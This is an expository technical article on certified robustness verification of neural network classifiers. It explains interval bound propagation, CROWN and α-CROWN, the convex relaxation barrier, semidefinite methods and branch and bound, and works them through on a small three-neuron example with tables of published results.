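# Certified robustness verification of neural networks compared with perturbation testing

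## What a robustness claim says

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns a score for every possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. A classifier is robust at an input if small changes to that input leave the answer right. Engineers can gather evidence for robustness by running the network on altered inputs and checking its answers. They pick these inputs by hand, at random or through a search for the worst case. They can also use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on the network's output for every input in a stated set. If the limits are tight enough, they prove that no input in the set changes the answer.

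The question dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every image they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made an image classifier mislabel it. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Testing with random noise was a poor way to find them. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

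### The network, the region and the margin

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, called biases. Every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit that computes one of these numbers is called a neuron. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are fixed.

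Each ReLU either passes its input or blocks it, so the network is linear on each region of input space where the pattern of passing and blocking stays the same. The worst input within any one region is easy to find, but n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, so there can be too many regions to check one by one.

A robustness claim also needs an input region, the set of inputs it covers. This is usually a ball around a given input x₀, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every input in which no coordinate differs from x₀ by more than ε. The ℓ2 ball contains every input whose straight-line distance from x₀ is at most ε. In two dimensions, the first is a square and the second is a disc. In many dimensions, the two differ so much that a radius means very little unless the norm is also given. For example, an image from MNIST, the standard collection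 of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, usually scaled to values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.1 at once, which moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, if one pixel changes by 0.1, no other pixel can change at all.

The last ingredient is the property, the condition that the output must satisfy everywhere in the region. For a classifier it is a condition on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

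margin(x) = score of the correct class at x − highest score among the other classes at x

The answer is right while the margin is positive. Writing f for the margin and C for the region, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state the claim in its standard form:

for all x in C, f(x) > 0

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) uses the equivalent statement that the minimum of the margin over the region is positive. A classifier with ten labels has nine rival scores, so the claim amounts to nine inequalities that must all hold. The same form covers properties unrelated to labels. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, f expresses whether a neural network controller keeps a physical system stable.

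### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) + 0.5

Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], so that the inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), which is a square. The margin f is the score of the correct class, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, minus the score of its only rival, 2·ReLU(x₁). At the centre, f(0, 0) = 0.5, so the network classifies that point correctly. The robustness claim to verify is that f is positive on the whole square.

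The results at a few points are encouraging. At (1, 1) the terms are 2 + 0 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, at (1, 0) they are 1 + 1 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, and at (0, 1) they are 1 + 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. But the square contains infinitely many points, so spot checks alone cannot prove that the claim holds for all of them.

A short argument settles it. Write a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Then a + b = 2x₁, and 2·ReLU(x₁) = ReLU(2x₁) = ReLU(a + b), because doubling a number before or after the ReLU gives the same result. So

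f(x) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(a + b) + 0.5

Now ReLU(a) ≥ a and ReLU(b) ≥ b, so ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) is at least a + b. It is also at least 0, since neither term can be negative. A number that is at least a + b and at least 0 is at least the larger of the two, and the larger of the two is ReLU(a + b). Hence ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≥ ReLU(a + b), and f(x) ≥ 0.5 everywhere. The value 0.5 does occur, at (0, 0) among other places, so the true minimum is exactly 0.5 and the claim holds. (In full, f equals 0.5 wherever |x₂| ≤ |x₁| and 0.5 + |x₂| − |x₁| elsewhere.)

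The proof works because the third neuron happens to cancel against the other two. Nobody can count on finding such a pattern in a network with thousands of neurons, so a verifier instead computes a certified lower bound, a number that is provably below f throughout the region but may be well below the true minimum. Here any certified lower bound above 0 would prove the claim. A bound of −1 would be valid but would neither prove nor disprove it.

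### Proofs, counterexamples and undecided cases

A robustness claim is true only if every input in the region has a positive margin. A single input with a margin of zero or less, called a counterexample, refutes the claim, and anyone can check it by running the network once. For example, if the claim about the small network had been f(x) > 0.6, the point (0, 0) would have refuted it. Proving a claim requires an argument that covers every input in the region, including those that nobody will ever run, so a search that finds no counterexample is not a proof.

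The rules of the field's annual competition reflect the difference. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe each problem as a network, a property and a time limit. The file that specifies the property describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits that description. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide the offending input, which the organisers run through the network. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and an undecided problem earns nothing, so a tool that guesses will lose many points.

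That leaves three possible verdicts: proved, falsified and unknown. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that has won the competition every year since 2021, reports them as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". Unknown means that the computed bound was too loose to decide the question or that time ran out, so it does not show whether the network is robust. The literature does not always distinguish unknown from falsified. For example, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) describes robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify as inputs it has identified as non-robust.

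A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless, so most of the effort in the field goes into answering "unknown" less often while staying sound. Even when a method is sound on paper, a bug in the implementation can make the verifier unsound, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

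Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a 2017 result of Katz and colleagues that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking*, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. This hardly matters for very small networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies the complete verifier Marabou to ReLU networks with one layer of ten neurons, for a space application, and always gets a definite answer. On larger networks, a verifier may run out of time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, since it resolves only some of its queries. Because it is complete, however, it can resolve more of them if the limit is extended.

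### Three accuracies and the order between them

Three common figures combine claims about single inputs into a result for a whole test set. Each counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proved robustness. True robust accuracy is the share for which the network is actually robust. Empirical robust accuracy is the share for which a given attack found no counterexample. An attack is an optimisation that searches the region for a counterexample.

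Their order follows from the definitions. If the verifier is sound, every input it certifies is truly robust, so the certified inputs are a subset of the robust ones. If an input is truly robust, its region holds no counterexample for an attack to find, so the robust inputs are a subset of those that survive the attack. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

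The first inequality relies on a sound verifier, and the second on an attack whose reported counterexamples are genuine and lie inside the region.

Researchers rarely know all three figures for one network. Tjeng and colleagues obtained them for several small MNIST classifiers by running a complete verifier until it had decided every test image. The table shows their error rates as accuracies for four networks of the same design, each trained for its own ℓ∞ radius. The certified figures come from an earlier, incomplete method. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the network's error.

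| Radius ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy (earlier method) | True robust accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

At ε = 0.1 the three figures nearly agree, and either method alone would have given a reasonable estimate. At ε = 0.4 they span 23 percentage points. The attack's figure was almost 10 points too high, and the bound was more than 13 points too low. Someone with only those two numbers could have concluded only that the true figure was between 37.51% and 60.78%.

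Accuracy under attack can be far higher than certified accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The first network was trained on adversarial examples. It kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of attacks, but a complete verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2%. The second was trained with certification in mind, and the corresponding figures were 70.71% and 64.4%. The first network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 1.2% and 73.26%, so its low certified figure does not show that it is fragile. The second network's true robust accuracy lies within the much narrower range of 64.4% to 70.71%.

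The ordering of the three accuracies is guaranteed only when all of them refer to the same inputs, and De Palma certified only the first 500 test images. On another dataset in the same comparison, the certified figure (32.6%) is slightly higher than the empirical one (32.30%). Maleki and Adibi derive the same two-sided interval but call its lower end, the certified share, "empirical robust accuracy", a term most readers would expect to mean the upper end.

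### What a certificate covers

A certificate, meaning a proved robustness claim, holds for one network, one region and one property. Each of these limits matters in practice.

A certificate applies only to the specific set of weights that was verified, so a retrained network has to be verified again. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of just 0.057 percentage points. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation across the ten networks of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may reflect how easy each network was to verify, since an image on which the verifier ran out of time counts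 the same as one with a counterexample.

A robustness claim also applies only to a specific region. In the same experiment, the average certified share was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at ε = 0.008. A certificate at one radius gives no assurance at a larger one, and a certificate for one image gives none for another. These certificates are local because each covers only inputs near one reference input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts them with global robustness, a condition on how the network's outputs for different inputs relate, and notes that most verification work addresses the local kind. A high certified share on one test set may not predict a high share on another. Le and Cao split their images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on the first half also did well on the second. They did on MNIST, but on photographs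 of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

Some authors, including Brau and colleagues, define robustness as the network giving the same answer throughout the region, whether or not that answer is correct. Under this definition, a network can be certified robust at an input it misclassifies. Using the input's correct label in the margin prevents this, but it still assumes that the label is correct for every other point in the region, which is false when the radius is large enough.

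The assumption that every input in a region deserves the same label can fail badly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. That radius allows a black pixel to rise to 0.4 and a white one to fall to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between them. The researchers altered digits by hand within this limit so that people would read them as different digits, and succeeded in 88% of cases. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 12% of the altered images. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because the classifier kept its original answer, as certified, on images for which that answer was no longer right. Whoever writes the requirement must judge whether all inputs in the region deserve the same label, since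 the verifier does not check this.

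## How linear relaxation computes a certified bound

Most verifiers that handle large networks compute certified lower bounds by relaxation: they enclose the network's true behaviour in something simpler, whose minimum they can calculate. The three-neuron network introduced above shows how far below the true minimum each method's bound falls. Its margin is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁) + 0.5

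with x₁ and x₂ each in [−1, 1], and its true minimum is 0.5.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest method, computes a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose the vector v entering a linear layer Wv + b lies between l and u. The range of the layer's output, in the form given by Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, has

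midpoint W(l + u)/2 + b and half-width |W|(u − l)/2

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the small network, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], and x₁ ranges over [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, the ranges are [0, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 1]. These ranges give f a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 2·1 + 0.5 = −1.5 and an upper bound of 2 + 2 − 0 + 0.5 = 4.5. The true range of f is [0.5, 1.5].

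Each neuron's range is exact here, but the bound loses precision because it combines the ranges as if the neurons could vary independently. To reach −1.5, the third neuron would have to output 1, which requires x₁ = 1, while the other two output 0. With x₁ = 1, the first outputs 0 only if x₂ ≤ −1 and the second only if x₂ ≥ 1. No input satisfies both conditions, but the intervals don't record how the neurons' outputs depend on the same inputs.

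### CROWN: straight lines in place of ReLUs

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method that tracks how each neuron depends on the input. A second group arrived at the same calculation and called it DeepPoly.

Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, the number that enters its ReLU, and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u throughout the region. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Either way it is linear and needs no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign. CROWN then encloses the output between two lines:

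αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α in [0, 1]

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards between them, so it stays below the line. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It never rises above the graph, because αz ≤ z when z is positive and αz ≤ 0 when z is negative.

The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where it exceeds it by −ul/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1 the error is 0.5, but with l = −0.01 and u = 1 it is only about 0.01. Tighter pre-activation bounds therefore improve the bounds computed from them.

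CROWN then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only the input remains. For a lower bound on f, a ReLU with a positive coefficient gets its lower line. A ReLU with a negative coefficient gets its upper line, since subtracting too much can only make the result too low. In the small network, the first two neurons get lower lines with slopes α₁ and α₂. The third has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x₁ + 1)/2, and −2·ReLU(x₁) ≥ −x₁ − 1. Adding the pieces gives

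f(x) ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ − 1 + 0.5 = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side is a linear function of the input, and minimising it over a box takes one step. Each coordinate goes to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum of a·x + c is

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

For an ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean norm of a replaces the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The table shows the result for four choices of slope in the small network.

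| α₁ | α₂ | Linear lower bound on f(x) | Its minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −x₁ − 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ − 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | x₂ − 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The usual rule sets each slope to 1 if u is greater than −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. Here u = −l for every neuron, so slopes of 0 and 1 give the same area, and any combination of them gives a bound of −1.5, the same as IBP. On larger networks CROWN is usually much tighter than IBP because it preserves the dependence between neurons that IBP discards.

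### Why the bound is sound

The lines for a neuron are valid only if its l and u are valid, and those come from bounds on earlier layers. The soundness proof therefore uses induction over the layers to show that the computed l and u at every layer enclose the true pre-activations for every input in the region.

The first layer's pre-activations are linear functions of the input, so their closed-form minimum and maximum over the region are exact. If l and u are valid bounds for every neuron in layers 1 to k, they are also valid for layer k + 1, by the following argument. The pre-activation of any neuron in layer k + 1 is a weighted sum of layer k's ReLU outputs, plus a constant. The input to each of those ReLUs lies between its l and u, so both of its lines are valid. Replacing each ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, or its upper line if its coefficient is negative, never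 increases the sum. The next step back, through the linear layer, is exact. Repeating these two steps down to the input gives a linear function that never exceeds the neuron's pre-activation in the region, so its minimum is a valid l. Exchanging the lines gives a valid u in the same way. At the output neuron, l is a certified lower bound on f.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but verifiers generally compute in floating point, so the guarantee holds only up to rounding error. LeCates and Wu (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their own tool in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

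A single backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues, but every hidden layer with unstable neurons needs its own passes to find l and u. Luna saves time by running IBP first and making backward passes only for neurons that IBP leaves unstable. A variant called CROWN-IBP takes less computation but gives a looser bound, because it uses the interval bounds for all hidden layers and makes only one backward pass, from the output.

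### α-CROWN: improving the slopes

The slopes need not follow a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (2020) tightened linear bounds of this kind with a fast gradient-based procedure, and the resulting method became known as α-CROWN. It treats the certified bound as a function of the slopes and changes them in the direction that raises it. In the small network that function is

L(α₁, α₂) = −0.5 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|

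When both slopes are 0, L = −1.5. Raising them together increases the second term and leaves the third at zero. Each increase of 0.1 in both slopes raises the bound by 0.2, until it reaches −0.5 when both slopes are 0.5. Any other pair of slopes makes at least one of the last two terms negative, so −0.5 is the best possible bound.

Every step of the optimisation gives a valid certified bound. The bound is sound for any slopes between 0 and 1, and after each step the method moves any slope outside this range to the nearest endpoint. The verifier can therefore stop after any step and keep the best bound so far. If the optimisation finds poor slopes, the bound is looser than it could be but still sound.

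An upper bound on f needs different slopes. Neurons with positive coefficients now use their upper lines, which are fixed, and the third neuron uses its lower line, with slope α₃. This gives f(x) ≤ (1 − 2α₃)x₁ + 2.5, whose maximum is 3.5 if α₃ is 0 or 1 and 2.5 if it is 0.5. LeCates and Wu optimise the slopes for the lower and upper bounds separately because a single set often gives less precise bounds.

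In a deeper network, the pre-activation bounds of hidden layers also depend on slopes. Luna gives each backward pass its own set of slopes and optimises all of them for the final bound. LeCates and Wu found that a step that improves the output bound can loosen a hidden layer's bounds, which makes more neurons unstable and later bounds worse. Luna prevents this by keeping the tightest l and u found so far for every hidden neuron. Each of these bounds was valid when computed, so their combination is also valid.

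### From layered networks to computation graphs

Early implementations used hand-written propagation rules for particular kinds of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) generalised these implementations in a library called auto_LiRPA (automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). The library accepts any computation graph, meaning a set of elementary operations in which each output feeds only into later operations. α,β-CROWN uses auto_LiRPA to compute bounds.

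Each operation needs one rule: given ranges for its inputs, return a linear function below its output and another above it. Linear operations such as convolution are their own exact bounds. For sin(z) on a range where the curve bends downwards, the rule takes the chord as the lower line and a tangent as the upper one. Multiplication is harder because it involves two varying quantities. If x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and expanding the product gives

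xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y

which is linear in x and y. For x and y in [−1, 1] it becomes xy ≥ −x − y − 1. Three similar inequalities complete the set, known as the McCormick envelope.

With these rules, backward substitution works on the whole graph. When an operation's output feeds several later ones, as in a network with skip connections, the substitution must add up the coefficients from all of them before continuing past that operation. Otherwise it would leave out part of the operation's effect on the output. The same method can bound a network's derivatives, since the chain rule can also be written as a computation graph. Li and colleagues use this to check stability conditions for continuous-time controllers.

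The method leaves many choices to the programmer, so two sound implementations can return different bounds. LeCates and Wu compared two implementations, Luna and auto_LiRPA, on 11 benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, giving each tool 20 optimisation steps on the same GPUs. On ten benchmarks, the average widths of the output ranges differed by less than 4%. On the eleventh, a set of networks that approximate controllers, auto_LiRPA's ranges were about 11% wider. Luna was roughly two to three times as fast.

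### The convex relaxation barrier

The best slopes raise the small network's bound to −0.5, but proving the property takes a bound above 0. A tighter relaxation of each ReLU seems the natural remedy. CROWN uses one lower line per neuron. The triangle relaxation uses both extreme ones at once, requiring the neuron's output y to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Minimising f subject to these inequalities is a linear program, an optimisation problem that software can solve exactly.

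For the small network it can be solved by hand. The first two outputs are lowest at their true values, and the third is highest on its upper line, so the program minimises

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ − 0.5

The two ReLUs sum to at least 2·ReLU(x₁), as the earlier hand proof showed, and 2·ReLU(x₁) − x₁ = |x₁|. The expression is therefore at least |x₁| − 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of −0.5 at the origin. At that point the true output of the third neuron is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5. With a weight of −2, this error lowers the bound by 1, which is the whole difference between −0.5 and the true minimum of 0.5.

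So the linear program does no better than α-CROWN. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is true in general when both use the same fixed pre-activation bounds, because optimised bound propagation then solves a problem equivalent to the linear program. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than such a program by also tightening the hidden layers' bounds, but in the small network those bounds are already exact, so no choice of slopes can prove the property, even though it is true.

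Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the limit applies to any verifier that replaces each activation function separately with a convex enclosure. These verifiers include IBP, CROWN and several methods that work on the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in which any feasible solution gives a valid lower bound. They proved that the dual methods cannot give tighter bounds than the best enclosure of each activation allows. For ReLU networks that enclosure is the triangle, so its linear program, with every hidden bound also computed by linear programming, gives the tightest bound that any of these verifiers can reach.

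Whether the limit matters in practice depends on how far it is from the true value. Salman and colleagues measured this gap by solving the full set of linear programs for many networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table converts their error rates to accuracies for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The fast method sets its lines by a fixed rule, and the exact solver was limited to an hour per problem. Where the solver ran out of time, the table gives the range it established.

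| Training | Radius ε | Certified by a fast linear method | Certified by the best triangle program | True robust accuracy (exact solver) | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33–79.57% | 79.63% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 86.60% | 89.96% | 94.22–95.82% | 95.83% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63–83.75% | 84.14% |
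| For certification | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

In the third row, the best possible relaxation certifies about 10 points more than the fast method but still misses at least 27 points of true robustness. The exact solver proved those images robust, so a weak attack does not explain the gap. The network in the last row was trained for certification, and even the fast method comes within 4 points of its true robustness, so the looseness depends on the network as well as the relaxation.

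A second experiment measured the largest radius at which each method could certify an image. On MNIST networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the triangle program could certify. For networks trained for certification, the ratio was below 1.5. These figures come from only ten images per dataset, and PGD may have missed closer counterexamples, which would explain part of the gap.

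### What tighter relaxations can and cannot express

One way past the barrier is to relax a ReLU over its neuron's individual inputs, rather than over only their weighted sum as the triangle does. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed such a relaxation, and its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest verifier that the barrier allows. In the first neuron of the small network, the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 give a pre-activation of 0, where the triangle allows an output of up to 1. The smallest convex enclosure over the two individual inputs allows only the true output, 0, because this point is a corner of the input square. The lower bound on f still stays at −0.5, because the loss comes from the third neuron, which has only one input.

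A multi-neuron relaxation encloses several ReLUs jointly. In the small network, whose three ReLU outputs are y₁, y₂ and y₃, the hand proof used the inequality y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2y₃, which no single-neuron relaxation can contain. Adding it to the linear program gives f ≥ 0.5, which is the exact minimum. In a large network, useful inequalities are hard to find because there are so many possible groups of neurons.

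Another option is to keep the relaxation and change the network, since many networks compute the same function and some are easier to bound. Baader and colleagues asked which functions have at least one ReLU network for which a given relaxation returns the exact range on every box. With the triangle relaxation or CROWN, such a network exists for every convex function of one input made of finitely many straight pieces. IBP is not exact on every box for any ReLU network that computes |x|. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which has a maximum of 1 on [−1, 1], but IBP gives an upper bound of 2.

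With two inputs, the triangle relaxation does not always give exact bounds, even for max(x, y). The obvious network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). When x and y range over [0, 1], the upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the relaxed maximum is 1.5, at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that every finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has the same problem. Any such network has points on the line x = y around which each neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Close to such a point, the network can be replaced, without loosening the triangle bounds, by the obvious one, whose bounds are inexact. The theorem applies only to exact bounds. An earlier result, cited in the same paper, shows that every continuous function on a closed, bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as close to the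 true range as desired, but it does not show that ordinary training will find that network.

A joint relaxation restores exactness for max(x, y). In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) relate the output of the ReLU to y as well as to x − y. This adds the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which lowers the maximum to 1. But they also proved that joint relaxations have their own barrier to exactness, even if they enclose all the neurons of a layer in the smallest possible convex set.

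In their example, the first layer has two outputs, u₁ and u₂. Their possible values form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this set. Any convex set containing (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function is 0. A convex relaxation that treats one layer at a time therefore cannot certify a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

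Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the barrier. Mao and colleagues showed that, for any fixed fraction of the layers less than all of them, the relaxation still fails on some network. They construct such a network by inserting layers that do nothing between the two parts of an example like this one. Their proofs have been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. Exact answers for every network therefore require something besides a fixed convex relaxation, such as splitting the input region into pieces on which the relaxation is exact.

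### Zonotopes, semidefinite programs and hybrids

Verifiers such as DeepZ instead use zonotopes, which take about as much computation as CROWN. A zonotope is a set described by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. These verifiers carry the zonotope through the network and bound each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), whereas CROWN can choose its lower slope freely. Salman and colleagues report that this freedom lets CROWN achieve better results than DeepZ. The zonotope does better on the small network because the ranges there are symmetric, which gives the parallel lines a slope of 0.5, the best choice in this case. It gives a bound of −0.5, compared with −1.5 from CROWN's usual slopes.

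Semidefinite programs give tighter bounds but require much more computation. They start from the exact ReLU constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The verifier replaces the products of variables with new variables, collected in a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. The matrix can represent how pairs of neurons vary together, which the triangle relaxation does not capture. But the matrix has about n² entries for n neurons, and the solving time grows roughly as n³. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best solvers become impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

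SDP-CROWN combines bound propagation with semidefinite methods for ℓ2 regions, where ordinary bound propagation is especially loose. CROWN derives its lines from a separate range for each neuron, which in effect encloses the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of CROWN's linear bound but uses a semidefinite argument to compute a better constant term that holds on the ball itself. This adds one parameter per layer.

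The same paper gives a two-dimensional example, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The upper lines for the box give the lower bound −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1. On the disc, the constant can rise to −1/√2, or about −0.71. This raises the bound's minimum over the disc from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the function's true minimum. For a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero, Chiu and colleagues proved that the new constant is the best possible and up to √n times smaller in magnitude than the old one. For deeper networks and other centres, the evidence is experimental.

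The table shows the share of 200 test images that each method certified on two of their networks, and the time per image. The ℓ2 radius was 1.0 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The Lipschitz method multiplies limits on how much each layer can stretch a change in its input, and its time is the total for computing that product.

| Method | MNIST, small fully connected network | CIFAR-10, about 65,000 neurons |
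|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 2.5% (47 s) |
| Triangle linear program | 9% (75 s) | too slow to run |
| Lipschitz product | 29% (0.02 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 63.5% (73 s) |
| Full semidefinite program | 53% (0.3 h) | too slow to run |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 54% | 72.5% |

On the small network, the full semidefinite program certified nearly every image that survived the attack, and SDP-CROWN certified far fewer. On the large network, SDP-CROWN closed most of the gap between the share of images α-CROWN certified and the share that survived the attack. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to limit how fast their outputs can change, which explains why the crude Lipschitz method does so well. The figures may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

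The case for using semidefinite programs is weaker for ℓ∞ regions, which box-based bounds fit exactly. Wang and colleagues compared a leading semidefinite verifier with linear bounds that take little compute and are applied repeatedly to smaller subproblems. The linear method certified more images in about a thousandth of the time.

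## How branch and bound turns bounds into a decision

When a certified bound is too loose to decide a property, a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into subproblems that together cover the region and bounds each one separately. The lowest of these bounds is a certified bound for the whole region, so the property holds if every subproblem has a bound above 0. The verifier splits any undecided subproblems again.

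### Splitting a neuron

Splitting an unstable ReLU gives an active case, where its pre-activation z is at least 0, and an inactive case, where z is at most 0. In both cases the neuron no longer needs a relaxation.

In the three-neuron network, the best choice of slopes gave a bound of −0.5, and the whole loss came from the third neuron, whose pre-activation is x₁. Splitting on the sign of x₁ removes that loss. If x₁ ≥ 0, the third neuron outputs x₁, and the lower lines for the other two give

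f(x) ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − 2x₁ + 0.5

With both slopes equal to 1, everything cancels except the constant, 0.5. If x₁ ≤ 0, the third neuron outputs 0, and

f(x) ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

With both slopes equal to 0, this is again 0.5. Both cases have a bound above 0, which proves the property. The bound also equals the true minimum.

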